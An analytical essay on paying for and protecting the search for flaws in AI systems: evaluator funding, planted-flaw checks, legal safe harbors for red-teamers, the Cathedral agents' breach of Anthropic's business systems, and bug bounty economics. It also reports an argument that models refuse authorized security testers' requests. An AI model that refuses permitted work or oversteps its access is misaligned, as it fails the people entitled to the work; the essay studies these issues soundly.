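A second inspector can check an emissions reading by measuring the same chimney again. Repeating an AI evaluator's tests can check the reported results in the same way, but won't reveal what the evaluator never tested. If the evaluator skipped medical advice in Polish, every result in its report could be correct and the system could still have a dangerous flaw there.

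One solution is to have a second evaluator search the same area independently, at perhaps twice the cost. Another is to plant known flaws in a test version of the system and count how many the evaluator finds. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar theoretical proposal by Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes what a monitor is watching and checks whether the monitor reports the change. Kalkar and colleagues suggest hiding simulated cases in evaluators' ordinary work.

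### Who else could pay?

Brundage and colleagues discuss several alternatives to the auditee-pays model but recommend none, because there is so little evidence on how well they work. Kalkar and colleagues want a compulsory pooled fund that companies would pay into but not control.

An oversight body would decide which evaluators were qualified. A separately governed administrator would collect fees from AI companies, assign an evaluator to each job and pay the evaluator. Evaluators would compete by submitting plans describing the system version, their methods and the evidence they needed. A company could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but could not choose one. The administrator would also keep a reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block that work.

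If such a fund charged each of the four developers in the jailbreak example $3,400, it could pay for the $13,600 of searching that would be best for everyone. The search would have a 97% chance of success and be worth about $4,800 to each developer, or about $1,400 after the fee. The fund could also send the finding to all four. But each developer would still rather let the others pay, so the fee has to be compulsory.

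Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, shows the problem with voluntary funding. Meta initially put $130 million into a trust to support the board for six years. Meta cannot take the money back, but the board depends on the company to add more.

A pooled fund moves much of the power from the developer to the administrator. If the administrator favors familiar evaluators or safe plans, whole classes of flaws may go unexamined. Developers still hold the information evaluators need. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an arbitrator settle disputes over access and that evaluators be allowed to report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a company couldn't pass by withholding records. Kalkar and colleagues work for organizations involved in AI evaluation, which might benefit from compulsory funding. Most of the institutions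 they describe don't exist yet.

A regulator could instead collect fees and do the checking itself. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their clinical trials, and they cannot choose a more lenient agency. But the companies still run the trials. A similar system for AI would pay officials to check developers' evidence, but it might not pay anyone to look for flaws the developers had missed. An agency that relied on these fees might also hesitate to upset the companies paying them.

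Fees can also fund the supervision of auditors. Public companies in the United States fund a board that inspects financial auditors' work, but they still hire and pay the auditors themselves. Brundage and colleagues want a similar board for AI. By punishing careless work, it could make an evaluator's reputation more valuable, though the evaluator would still depend on its client for future business.

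British financial regulators can order a firm to undergo an expert review at its own expense, and they may choose the expert themselves. This works well when there are already signs of trouble, but it is less useful for discovering a flaw nobody suspects.

If insurers hired the evaluators, developers would pay through their premiums. An insurer has reason to want to know about failures before it sells a policy, because it may have to pay for the harm later. But like a developer that can't pay for all the harm it causes, an insurer has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond the policy's limit. It might also keep the findings from its competitors. Trout and colleagues found that many insurers are covering the risks of AI agents under old policies without pricing those risks. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks, and to require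 frontier developers that sell to the state to carry explicit coverage.

Business customers could pay for evaluations of the systems they use. A hospital would care about errors in its discharge letters that a developer might never think to look for, and it could give the evaluator records of real use. But customers often lack information about the underlying model. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside software developer for data about its algorithm. When the state auditor asked for the data, the agency couldn't provide it reliably, completely and on time, which hindered later audits.

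Customers would also be tempted to free ride. If 500 hospitals used the same model and split the cost of a $200,000 evaluation, each would pay $400, but each would prefer to wait for the others to buy it. An industry association could collect the money, but it would still have little reason to pay for finding flaws that harm people outside the industry.

Philanthropists can fund searches for failures when no customer would, and an evaluator with a grant doesn't lose income when it angers a developer. But grants end, donors have their own priorities, and a developer can still refuse to give the evaluator access. Kalkar and colleagues also cite a concern that evaluators and developers' employees often belong to the same social circles and think alike about AI risks. If so, they may overlook the same failures no matter who pays.

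Some organizations get money from several funders. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, receives money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle manufacturers. Its committees evaluate projects independently of these sponsors, which makes it harder for either to influence the results.

### Standards, promises and laws

Evaluators have begun to set minimum conditions for their own work. METR and seven other organizations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Adan and colleagues explain that the forum's standard, AEF-1, calls for evaluators to have enough access, computing power and time to investigate properly. Evaluators should at least be able to send the model any questions they choose, and ideally be able to examine its internal workings. They should also control their methods and how they present the results. People who own shares in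 the developer, or whose immediate family does, should not evaluate it.

These conditions require that evaluators have time and computing power to explore as well as to run a fixed list of tests, which would help them find unexpected flaws. But AEF-1 assumes that an evaluator already has enough access for someone to assess. A developer that dislikes the conditions can look for a less demanding evaluator unless the law or its customers prevent this.

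Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 is the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company provides. Brundage and colleagues want leading developers to adopt level 2 soon, which would let auditors see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs.

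On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised to strengthen their internal controls, work with an independent external auditor to assess them, and set up board committees to review the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Kalkar and colleagues regard it as an endorsement of self-regulation. Auditors may also do little to find failures, since they can confirm that a company follows its procedures without looking for new flaws in its models.

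Legislators have focused on verification organizations, licensed independent bodies that would check whether AI systems meet set criteria. The table is based on Kalkar and colleagues' survey of American laws and proposals as of October 2026.

| Law or proposal | Status | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted April 2026 | A study of whether verification organizations would be useful |
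| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | A pilot with up to five organizations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yearly audits of large frontier developers for catastrophic risks from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Official status for qualified organizations, with no duty to hire one |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | A register of AI auditors by 2029 |
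| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | A voluntary license for organizations independent of the AI industry |
| Great American AI Act | Federal draft, June 2026 | Twice-yearly audits of frontier models by licensed organizations |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Twice-yearly assessments of very large frontier developers |

Of the enacted laws, only Illinois's requires developers to undergo audits. It requires auditors to be "financially independent" of frontier companies but doesn't name an authority to approve them. Much may depend on whether an auditor paid by the developer can count as financially independent.

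Some provisions could weaken the search for failures. In Connecticut, a company that passes verification can use the result to support its case in a civil lawsuit, which gives it more reason to seek a lenient evaluator. The Great American AI Act would protect verification organizations from lawsuits except for willful misconduct. This might encourage more people to enter the field, but evaluators would face less legal risk for carelessly missing a dangerous flaw.

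Kalkar and colleagues criticize the focus on frontier models and catastrophic risks. They want evaluators to examine how organizations use AI, because the same model may need close scrutiny when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails. But for the most dangerous failures, it makes sense to concentrate scarce evaluators on frontier developers, as long as the evaluators test the models in the settings where people use them and with the same tools.

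### Should evaluators earn more for finding more?

Kalkar and colleagues would pay evaluators for completing agreed stages of work, such as collecting data and submitting the final assessment, and would not pay them more for a favorable result or for finding more failures. This fits their view that an evaluator should have no interest in a particular outcome. Evaluators paid for each failure might exaggerate its severity, count one flaw as several, or concentrate on minor flaws that are easy to find.

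A flat fee doesn't reward extra effort. Suppose an evaluator notices something odd after finishing its planned tests. Investigating would cost $30,000 and have a 10% chance of revealing a serious flaw. If finding that flaw would prevent $2 million in harm, the investigation is worth $200,000 to society, but the evaluator would lose $30,000. Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, the evaluator could ask for a larger budget, though it might struggle to justify the request with only a 10% chance of success. A bonus of more than $300,000 for finding a serious flaw would make the investigation profitable on average. Bounties already pay outsiders for each valid finding.

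Gujarat's auditors earned more when their reports matched the repeat checks, not when they reported more violations. An AI fund could create a similar incentive by planting flaws in a test version and paying evaluators for each one they find. If the administrator planted ten and paid $15,000 for each, an evaluator could recover the cost of $30,000 of extra work by finding two more. Evaluators wouldn't know which flaws were planted, so they would have reason to search thoroughly. They would also gain nothing by exaggerating the real ones.

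But administrators can plant only the kinds of flaws they have thought of, and evaluators may learn to look for those. A bonus for finding real flaws would reward evaluators for looking further. To discourage exaggeration, the fund could pay the bonus only for serious flaws that a second evaluator has confirmed.

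## What does a safe harbor change for outside researchers?

Unlike an evaluator under contract, an outside researcher usually doesn't have the developer's permission to attack its system, and may break the developer's rules just by testing whether the model will break them. A safe harbor is a promise or rule that good-faith testing within set limits will not lead to legal action or loss of access. In the hypothetical jailbreak example, it would remove the $800 for legal risk from the finder's $10,000 total cost. But legal risk also affects which failures people are willing to look for, which may matter more for safety than the $800.

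### What researchers risk

The most immediate danger for outside researchers is losing an account. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues found that the terms of service of popular systems, including those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, prohibited much of what a tester has to do, such as jailbreaking a model. A company could close an account without giving a reason or hearing an appeal. Longpre and colleagues knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research.

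Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended the most accounts. It repeatedly banned an artist who had shown that its generator could produce plagiarized images. The company gave no refunds, so the artist quickly lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and it blocked the credit cards and email addresses the artist needed to open new accounts. For an academic, a ban can be worse, because it also stops every other project that depends on the same model.

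Lawsuits are rarer but much more expensive. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 US law, lets a company sue someone who enters its computers without authorization or goes beyond the access they have. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the act in *Van Buren v. United States*, holding that people don't violate it merely by using their legitimate access for a forbidden purpose. That makes it harder to win a case against someone who logs in normally and gets a model to break its rules, but a company can still threaten to sue.

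Copyright law adds another risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical protections that control access to copyrighted works, and a developer might argue that its safeguards are such protections. Both laws carry criminal penalties in some cases. OpenAI made a similar argument when The New York Times sued it for copyright infringement, asking the judge to dismiss the case and alleging that the newspaper's research into ChatGPT amounted to hacking.

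Fear of these consequences can keep researchers from studying the worst failures. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who chose mild attacks over dangerous ones, or tested a model's text when its images or tool use might have been more harmful. Some shared sensitive findings only with close colleagues. Much of the testing concentrated on Meta's Llama 2, which anyone could download and attack without risking an account, and on OpenAI's models, where enforcement was often lax. If researchers choose their targets this way, a dangerous flaw in a strictly policed model may go unnoticed for longer than a minor one in an open model.

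These observations come from informal conversations among people who wanted the rules to change, so they could overstate the problem. They could also understate it, because the conversations left out anyone who had been too worried to start research.

### The proposal of 2024

Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for two promises, one about lawsuits and one about accounts. Under the first, a company would not sue good-faith researchers under section 1201 and would treat their work as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It would also waive the parts of its terms that forbid the testing. If someone else sued a researcher, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

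A company that promised not to sue could still close a researcher's account. Under the technical promise, it would therefore make all reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts used for such research, and it would restore any account it closed by mistake. It could not restrict research on the grounds that the results might hurt its interests. It would also run an access program with independent review of applications, and let suspended researchers appeal.

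In return for the safe harbor, researchers would test only the systems the policy covers, and avoid disrupting services, destroying data or invading anyone's privacy. If a flaw exposed other people's data, they would stop testing, report it immediately and delete their copies. They would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

The proposal takes its definition of good faith from a 2022 US Department of Justice policy. Under that policy, researchers act in good faith if they access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to improve security or safety. Longpre and colleagues extend this definition beyond security to any behavior that a developer's usage policy forbids, so it would also cover someone who tests whether a chatbot encourages self-harm.

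Who decides whether a researcher met the standard may matter more than how the standard is worded. In 2023, Anthropic's and Meta's policies left that decision to the companies' "final and sole discretion". A company could therefore withdraw its protection after seeing an embarrassing result, which is when the researcher needs it. Under the proposal, protection would depend on how the researcher behaved, as judged afterward, by a court if necessary. For example, someone who published other people's medical records would not be protected by being a professor.

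Decisions about researchers' account access need to be made faster than courts can make them. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities, charities or a public body approve researchers in advance and issue them access keys. Each organization would be responsible for misuse of the keys it issued. Meta has used the University of Michigan as an intermediary of this kind for research on its social media data.

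In another version of the proposal, researchers would register a plan before they begin, with their affiliation, topics and timetable. When the company's software flags an account, staff would look for a plan and could suspend the account if there is none. Otherwise, they would check whether the researcher belongs to a recognized institution, whether the flagged prompts fit the plan, and whether the researcher has broken the disclosure rules. Researchers could appeal a suspension, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get an answer within perhaps 30 days.

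This procedure would be quick for a university team. It would be less useful to the artist whom Midjourney suspended, who might have failed the check on institutions, or to a nurse who noticed a dangerous answer at work and wanted to see how often it recurred. A company could reduce this problem by letting an established charity vouch for people without an academic post.

### What companies have promised

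The proposal included a survey of company policies in early 2024. This table gives the parts that matter most for outside researchers.

| Company | Protection for researchers | Reasons given when it blocked a user | Appeal against enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and, from January 2024, academic research on model safety | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research only, at its own discretion | No | No |
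| Meta | Security and privacy research only, at its own discretion | No | No |
| Cohere | Attacks allowed if the tester reported harmful outputs immediately | No | No |
| Google | None | In part | No |
| Inflection | None | In part | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | Yes |

OpenAI broadened its protection after reading a draft of the proposal. Longpre and colleagues thought the protection's scope was still ambiguous, and OpenAI did not reply when they wrote to ask how its usage policy applied to research.

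The table is now out of date, and some companies have become more welcoming. Anthropic's protection once excluded jailbreaks, but since July 2026 anyone may report cybersecurity jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 to the company. OpenAI's security page welcomes "hackers acting in good faith", but the page itself makes no promise about lawsuits or accounts and refers researchers to the rules of the company's bounty program. An invitation to send reports doesn't necessarily authorize the testing that produces them. The study behind the FLARE-AI reporting form found in 2025 that some researchers still kept quiet for fear of legal trouble.

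A standard safe harbor text would spare researchers from interpreting each company's terms. HackerOne (2026), which runs bounty and disclosure programs for other organizations, published one in January called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. An organization that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support researchers if a third party sues them over the authorized work.

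These commitments closely resemble the legal promise of 2024. HackerOne's announcement doesn't mention a right to appeal a suspension or an independent judge of good faith, so it offers less protection for researchers' accounts. It names no adopters. It lists Anthropic, General Motors and the US Department of Defense as HackerOne customers, but customers can choose whether to adopt the text.

The safe harbor covers only AI systems that the adopting organization owns or controls. Someone who tests one jailbreak on four developers' models would need a promise not to sue from each, and any developer that refused could still sue. Researchers looking for flaws that transfer between models therefore gain the least when companies adopt the safe harbor one at a time.

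### What the law promises

A law could protect researchers from every company at once. So far, American law has done this mainly for conventional security research. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. Testing a chatbot for bias or dangerous medical advice may not count as security research.

The copyright rules could have changed in 2024 through the US Copyright Office's review of temporary exemptions from section 1201, which happens every three years. One exemption already protects good-faith security research. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for another to cover research on bias in generative AI. The request grew to include what IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) calls "trustworthiness" research, such as tests for outputs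 that are sexually explicit or infringe copyright.

Shira Perlmutter, the head of the U.S. Copyright Office, recommended against the exemption AI researchers had sought from section 1201 of the DMCA. She agreed that trustworthy AI is important but found that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their online platforms and had little to do with section 1201, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. Congress or another agency might be better placed to help. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, had taken a different view. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, adopted Perlmutter's recommendations in full (U.S. Copyright Office, *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding*, 2024).

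Perlmutter had a point, because even with an exemption, a company could have closed a researcher's account for breaking its terms, which is the more common problem. But the decision also shows how hard it is to prove that fear prevents research. Under the U.S. Copyright Office's final rule (2024), the evidence has to show that an exemption is more likely than not to meet the legal conditions, and studies that researchers were too afraid to begin leave little evidence.

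The U.S. Copyright Office accepted petitions for the next round until August 24, 2026, and on October 28 it grouped the requests for new or broader exemptions into ten classes. Its summary, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), doesn't say whether any of them covers AI research. Supporters must submit their evidence by December 7, opponents have until February 22, 2027, and successful exemptions would normally begin that October. The office intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for medical device repairs, so the exemption for security research looks likely to be renewed.

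State legislatures have paid more attention to AI developers than to researchers. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) reviews ten measures on frontier AI, four of them already law, from seven states. Disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection for security researchers, found that none of the measures creates an offense for researchers or makes them liable, but none contains a safe harbor for authorized security research that uses a frontier model.

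The review mainly covers people who use a model to test other systems, such as by looking for weaknesses in a hospital's network with the hospital's permission. It also matters for finding AI flaws, because testers increasingly use one model to attack another. If the attacking model refuses to help, the search takes longer and costs more.

Disclose.io argues that the measures could make such refusals more common. A developer must plan for the risk that its model will assist a catastrophic cyberattack. The thresholds are more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries in most of the measures, or more than $1 billion in damage, far above the harm any authorized test would cause. But the developer can't wait for a catastrophe, so it limits the abilities that might lead to one. An honest tester's request can look the same as a criminal's, and most of the measures give the developer no reason to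 check who authorized the work. Disclose.io acknowledges that its argument is an inference, and developers were refusing such requests before legislators drafted any of these measures.

Connecticut's law comes closest to a remedy. It defines a cyberattack as access that damages data or a system and is either unauthorized or beyond the authorization given. An authorized test is therefore not among the dangers that developers must plan for. A safe harbor would go further by forbidding developers to treat the test as misuse.

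### The Cathedral dispute

In October 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and Cathedral, a security startup, showed that a company and outside researchers can disagree about good faith even when the company has invited people to look for flaws. Cathedral's AI agents, working under Anthropic's bounty program, entered the company's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and internal messages about advanced models.

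Cathedral said that it had accessed as little data as possible, in line with good practice in security research. It regarded the weakness as a warning for every American company, because ordinary office software had provided a way into one of the country's most advanced companies.

Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems. It accused Cathedral of breaking the program's rules by not disclosing everything it had done there, and of exaggerating the danger to national security. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that the researchers reached no customer conversations, source code or model weights. Anthropic also said they had first spent several days trying and failing to break into its own software.

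凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Washington Post's reporting, adds that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic cut off the access that day. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report at the newspaper's request and concluded that the researchers had found a significant problem. He also thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software suppliers better.

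Both sides could be partly right, since a finding can be true and valuable even if the finder broke the rules. The 2024 proposal requires researchers to stop as soon as they see other people's data, and records of the agents' activity would show whether Cathedral stopped. An independent reviewer could compare those records with what Cathedral told Anthropic. Without that review, the public has only the competing accounts of Anthropic, whose defenses had failed, and Cathedral, which sells security tools.

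Cathedral's motives further complicate the question. Investors have valued it at $1.4 billion, and testing a famous target is good advertising. One of its founders had reportedly been involved in a conflict between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The Justice Department's definition requires researchers to access a computer "solely" for good-faith work, which could exclude many people who also hope for customers, a publication or a bounty. Judging researchers by their conduct is easier than judging their motives and has little downside, since the public benefits from a careful search whatever the researcher hoped to gain.

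The case also shows two gaps in the usual safe harbor promises. Anthropic can authorize people to attack its own systems, but it cannot waive the rights of the suppliers whose software Cathedral's agents used to get in. Most rules also assume that the researcher is a person who will stop on noticing, for example, a salary list. An agent may open hundreds of files before anyone looks, so a safe harbor for automated testing should require researchers to set limits in advance and keep a complete log.

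### Attackers, secrets and costs

A company might fear that criminals will pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbor protects only people who follow its rules, so anyone who uses a flaw to steal or sells it to a thief can still be sued or prosecuted. This is a good answer when the harm comes after the test, but a weaker one when the output itself is dangerous. Someone who gets a model to produce working instructions for a biological weapon already has them, and won't care about losing legal protection months later. For such tests, it makes sense to approve researchers beforehand. Anthropic already does this in its program for weapons-related jailbreaks, but a company that approves researchers itself can also exclude its critics.

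The promise about accounts is easier to abuse, because an attacker might register as a researcher to avoid suspension. Registration limits how many cases staff must examine. Suppose a developer flags 5,000 accounts in a month for prompts about hacking, and 25 belong to registered researchers. It can suspend the other 4,975 as before. At two hours per case and $50 an hour, examining the 25 would cost $2,500. Appeals could add more to the bill. If 200 suspended users claimed to be researchers, reviewing their cases at the same rate would cost $20,000 a month, which a large developer could afford but a small one might not. If universities approved researchers, they would take over some of this work.

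Researchers might also publish details that attackers can use. Under the proposal, they would lose protection if they published before the agreed period ended, so offering a safe harbor gives a developer some control over timing, which it would not have over an anonymous post. The length of the period is harder to settle, because ninety days may be too short for a flaw such as prompt injection, which developers don't know how to remove completely, and too long when other people are likely to find the same flaw.

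Anthropic expects AI to make such rediscovery more common. From 2027 it will allow only 30 days before disclosing serious bugs that it reports to others, according to Zorz (2026) in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*. A researcher who gave Anthropic the customary 90 days would be allowing it three times as long.

Privacy limits a safe harbor more firmly, because a company's promise cannot remove a customer's own right to complain or sue. To show that a chatbot reveals customers' records, a researcher may have to see at least one real record without the customer's consent. Researchers can often avoid this by creating two accounts of their own and trying to read one account's records from the other. When they can't, the duty to stop, report and delete keeps the intrusion small.

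Developers also worry about trade secrets, such as the hidden instructions that shape a model's behavior. Longpre and colleagues admit that confidentiality becomes harder to enforce as more researchers gain access, and they call for more study of these tradeoffs.

### What protection leaves unpaid

There is better evidence that fear reduces research than that safe harbors restore it. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2023 report that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying the social network X because they feared a lawsuit from its owner, Elon Musk. For software security, neither their proposal nor HackerOne's announcement gives figures on whether companies received more vulnerability reports after promising not to sue. Even a rise would be hard to interpret if a company had started paying bounties at the same time. HackerOne says many organizations have adopted the safe harbor it introduced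 for conventional software in 2022, which shows that companies can accept such terms.

A safe harbor should have some effect, because an honest company gives up little by promising not to sue, and the promise removes a risk that could ruin an individual. The effect probably depends on how the researcher is funded. If a university pays for the working time and model access in the invented ledger, the researcher bears only the legal risk, which a safe harbor removes. A researcher who works unpaid still loses $9,200 even with a safe harbor.

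Unpaid researchers may value a safe harbor more than paid ones do, because no employer's lawyers would defend them. But they still need income during the 160 hours the work takes. The people most likely to notice failures in a little-tested language or occupation are often not paid to study AI, so legal protection alone may mostly lead to more searching by people who were already well placed to do it.

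A safe harbor also doesn't oblige a company to give researchers deeper access. Longpre and colleagues note that careful tests often require a version of the model that doesn't change during the study, and information about its internal workings that the public service doesn't provide. Their safe harbor wording also relies on American laws, so a tester in Nairobi or Warsaw would need promises that fit local law.

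For the unpaid finder of the invented jailbreak, a safe harbor lowers the bounty needed to break even from $10,000 to $9,200.

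## What do bounties find, and at what price?

A promise of $9,200 covers the finder's costs only if the money is certain to arrive. Bounty hunters, people who search for flaws in the hope of a reward, have to decide whether to start before they know there is anything to find. Companies also usually pay only the first person to report a flaw. If *p* is the chance of finding a valid flaw, *d* the chance that someone else reports it first, *R* the reward and *c* the cost of time and model access, the hunter's expected gain is

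*p* × (1 − *d*) × *R* − *c*.

Suppose a search takes 40 hours, worth $2,000 at $50 an hour, and has a 25% chance of success. With a $10,000 reward and a 20% risk that another hunter reports the flaw first and takes the reward, the hunter breaks even on average. If that risk rises to 50%, the hunter loses $750 on average. The ledger for the invented jailbreak includes dead ends but not this risk. A 20% risk of coming second would raise the bounty its finder needs from $9,200 to $11,500.

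The competitor may be the company itself, as it was for the people who found the Claude flaw Willison described and were not paid. Bounty hunters can only guess how likely this is.

Some hunters want more than the bounty, since a famous finding can lead to a job or bring in customers. On November 2, 2026, the month after Cathedral's dispute with Anthropic, OpenAI announced that Cathedral's researchers would help test OpenAI's defenses. For a security startup, such work may be worth far more than a bounty.

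### Why hunters move on

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied how a hunter's prospects change as a search goes on. They used records of rewards from 35 public programs on HackerOne up to February 2016. In their model, a hunter who has already found *k* bugs in a program has a chance *P*(*k*) of finding another, and each bug makes the next one harder to find:

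*P*(*k* + 1) = β × *P*(*k*), where β is less than 1.

The expected payoff is this chance multiplied by the reward. Maillart and colleagues left out the cost of searching because they had no good data on it, but a hunter would count it. The table uses invented numbers: a reward of $1,000 per bug, $300 of work per attempt, and β = 0.6. As in the model, the hunter is certain to find the first bug.

| Bug | Chance of finding it | Expected reward | Expected gain after $300 of work | Reward needed to break even |
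|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | $1,000 | +$700 | $300 |
| Second | 60% | $600 | +$300 | $500 |
| Third | 36% | $360 | +$60 | $833 |
| Fourth | 22% | $216 | −$84 | $1,389 |
| Fifth | 13% | $130 | −$170 | $2,315 |

This hunter should stop after the third bug unless the company pays more. If another company opens a program with the same odds, the hunter should leave sooner, because the first bug there is worth $700 and the second bug here is worth only $300.

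Real hunters behaved much like this. Most programs received a burst of reports in their first weeks, followed by a slow decline. A program typically received about 40% as many reports a week once it was ten times as old. In the simplest version of the analysis, each new program that opened in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing program. Bugs found later earned higher rewards, but the increase didn't make up for the lower odds of finding them.

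OpenAI's security bounty began with a similar burst. Pringle (2023), in *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'*, reported that the program had turned up 14 flaws within 24 hours of its launch. The total had reached 409 by late March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. After the first day, every 14 additional flaws took more than five weeks on average.

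Maillart and colleagues also found that a program with twice as many hunters received slightly more than twice as many valid reports. They think this is because people have different skills and habits, so a newcomer can find what an expert has missed. They advise companies to keep recruiting new people instead of concentrating on those who have already done well, and to draw attention to major changes in their software. The correlation could partly arise because programs with many easy bugs attract more hunters. But the advice suits AI, where someone who knows nursing or Kiswahili may find a failure that a jailbreak specialist wouldn't look for.

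A company could also raise its reward as the search gets harder. Maillart and colleagues describe a proposal by Ozment in which the reward starts low and grows until someone claims it. Hunters who wait will earn more, but only if nobody else claims the reward first. Suppose a bounty for a universal jailbreak starts at $5,000, rises by $5,000 a week, and goes unclaimed until it reaches $40,000. The developer then has some evidence that honest hunters couldn't or wouldn't find one for $35,000. However, a hunter may withhold a dangerous flaw for weeks while the reward rises.

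### What Google got for tripling its top reward

In July 2024 Google raised the top reward in its main bounty program from $31,337 to $101,010. It had barely changed the rewards since 2013. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), Wang, Banchio and colleagues, all affiliated with Google, used the company's internal records to study what happened next.

The study covers 957 bugs that 487 researchers reported between January 2023 and December 2024. It excludes duplicates and any reports that Google did not confirm as vulnerabilities. It compares these bugs with 367 from two other Google programs that had kept their rewards the same. The data stop at the end of 2024 because AI tools for finding bugs became popular in 2025 and other companies raised their rewards.

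After rewards increased, the number of bugs rose 37%, from 35.4 to 48.3 a month. Because reports might have been rising anyway, Wang and colleagues also fitted separate trends to the months before and after the increase in rewards and measured the jump between them. They estimated a jump of ten bugs a month, with a 95% confidence interval of −8 to 28, so the higher rewards may have had no effect on the total.

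The evidence is stronger for the most valuable bugs. Google received three more bugs a month in its most sensitive products, where a flaw could have global impact. The estimated sudden jump was 2.3 a month, and a result that large would be unlikely if the rewards had made no difference (*p* = 0.028). Reports that Google marks as high merit for their exceptional quality rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, though the evidence of a sudden jump was slightly weaker. The comparison programs had no significant increase in any of these categories.

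Wang and colleagues give the average reward in each period, so we can calculate the price of an additional bug. Before the change, Google received 9.88 bugs of high or critical severity a month and paid an average of $2,292 for each, or about $22,600 in total. Afterward it received 15.33 and paid an average of $7,558, or about $115,900. It spent $93,200 more a month for 5.45 more bugs, so each additional bug cost about $17,100. The categories in the table overlap.

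| Type of bug | Bugs per month, before and after | Average reward, before and after | Price of each additional bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 → 48.3 | $1,507 → $4,175 | $11,500 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 → 15.3 | $2,292 → $7,558 | $17,100 |
| High merit | 1.5 → 4.7 | $5,064 → $13,017 | $16,800 |

An additional severe bug cost more than twice the average reward because Google also had to pay more for the bugs it would have received anyway. Those higher payments accounted for $52,000 of the extra $93,200. A company can reduce this expense by raising rewards only for the flaws it most wants to find. Google partly did this by leaving the rewards for its least important products almost unchanged.

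The $17,100 estimate is rough and could be too low. It assumes that the higher rewards caused the whole increase in severe bugs, but the test for a sudden jump was inconclusive for that category. If half the increase would have happened anyway, each additional bug cost about $32,000. The average reward also depends on which bugs people report, and it rose by 76% even in the comparison programs. The $17,100 estimate leaves out what Google spent on checking reports, and nobody knows how many of the bugs its own engineers would soon have found.

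After increasing, the number of the most valuable bugs seemed to taper off later in 2025, perhaps because hunters had already found the easier ones, as Maillart and colleagues' model would predict.

Whether $17,100 is a good price depends on the buyer. In the jailbreak example, a developer acting alone would offer at most $5,000, well below the $9,200 the finder needs. If a developer bases its bounty on its own losses, the bounty will therefore be too low for flaws that mainly harm other people. A pooled fund could add to it.

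Bounty programs also compete with buyers who want to use the flaws. Wang and colleagues note that exploit brokers, who buy and resell ways to break into software, tend to offer far more than bounty programs, though only for a few types of bug.

### Professionals and people who stumble on a flaw

Under the higher rewards, researchers already in Google's program found more of the most valuable bugs, and a small group of newcomers were unusually productive. The rewards did not bring in more newcomers each month, and most newcomers never found a valid bug.

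Wang and colleagues explain this pattern by dividing researchers into two types. Professional researchers earn much of their income from finding bugs, so they go where the pay is best and take on harder searches when the reward justifies them. Incidental researchers, who are the majority, come across bugs while using a product or look for them as a hobby. They need enough money to make writing a report worthwhile, but paying more than that has little effect. This is an interpretation, because the records don't show why anyone took part, but it explains why reports of the most valuable bugs increased while the number of newcomers did not.

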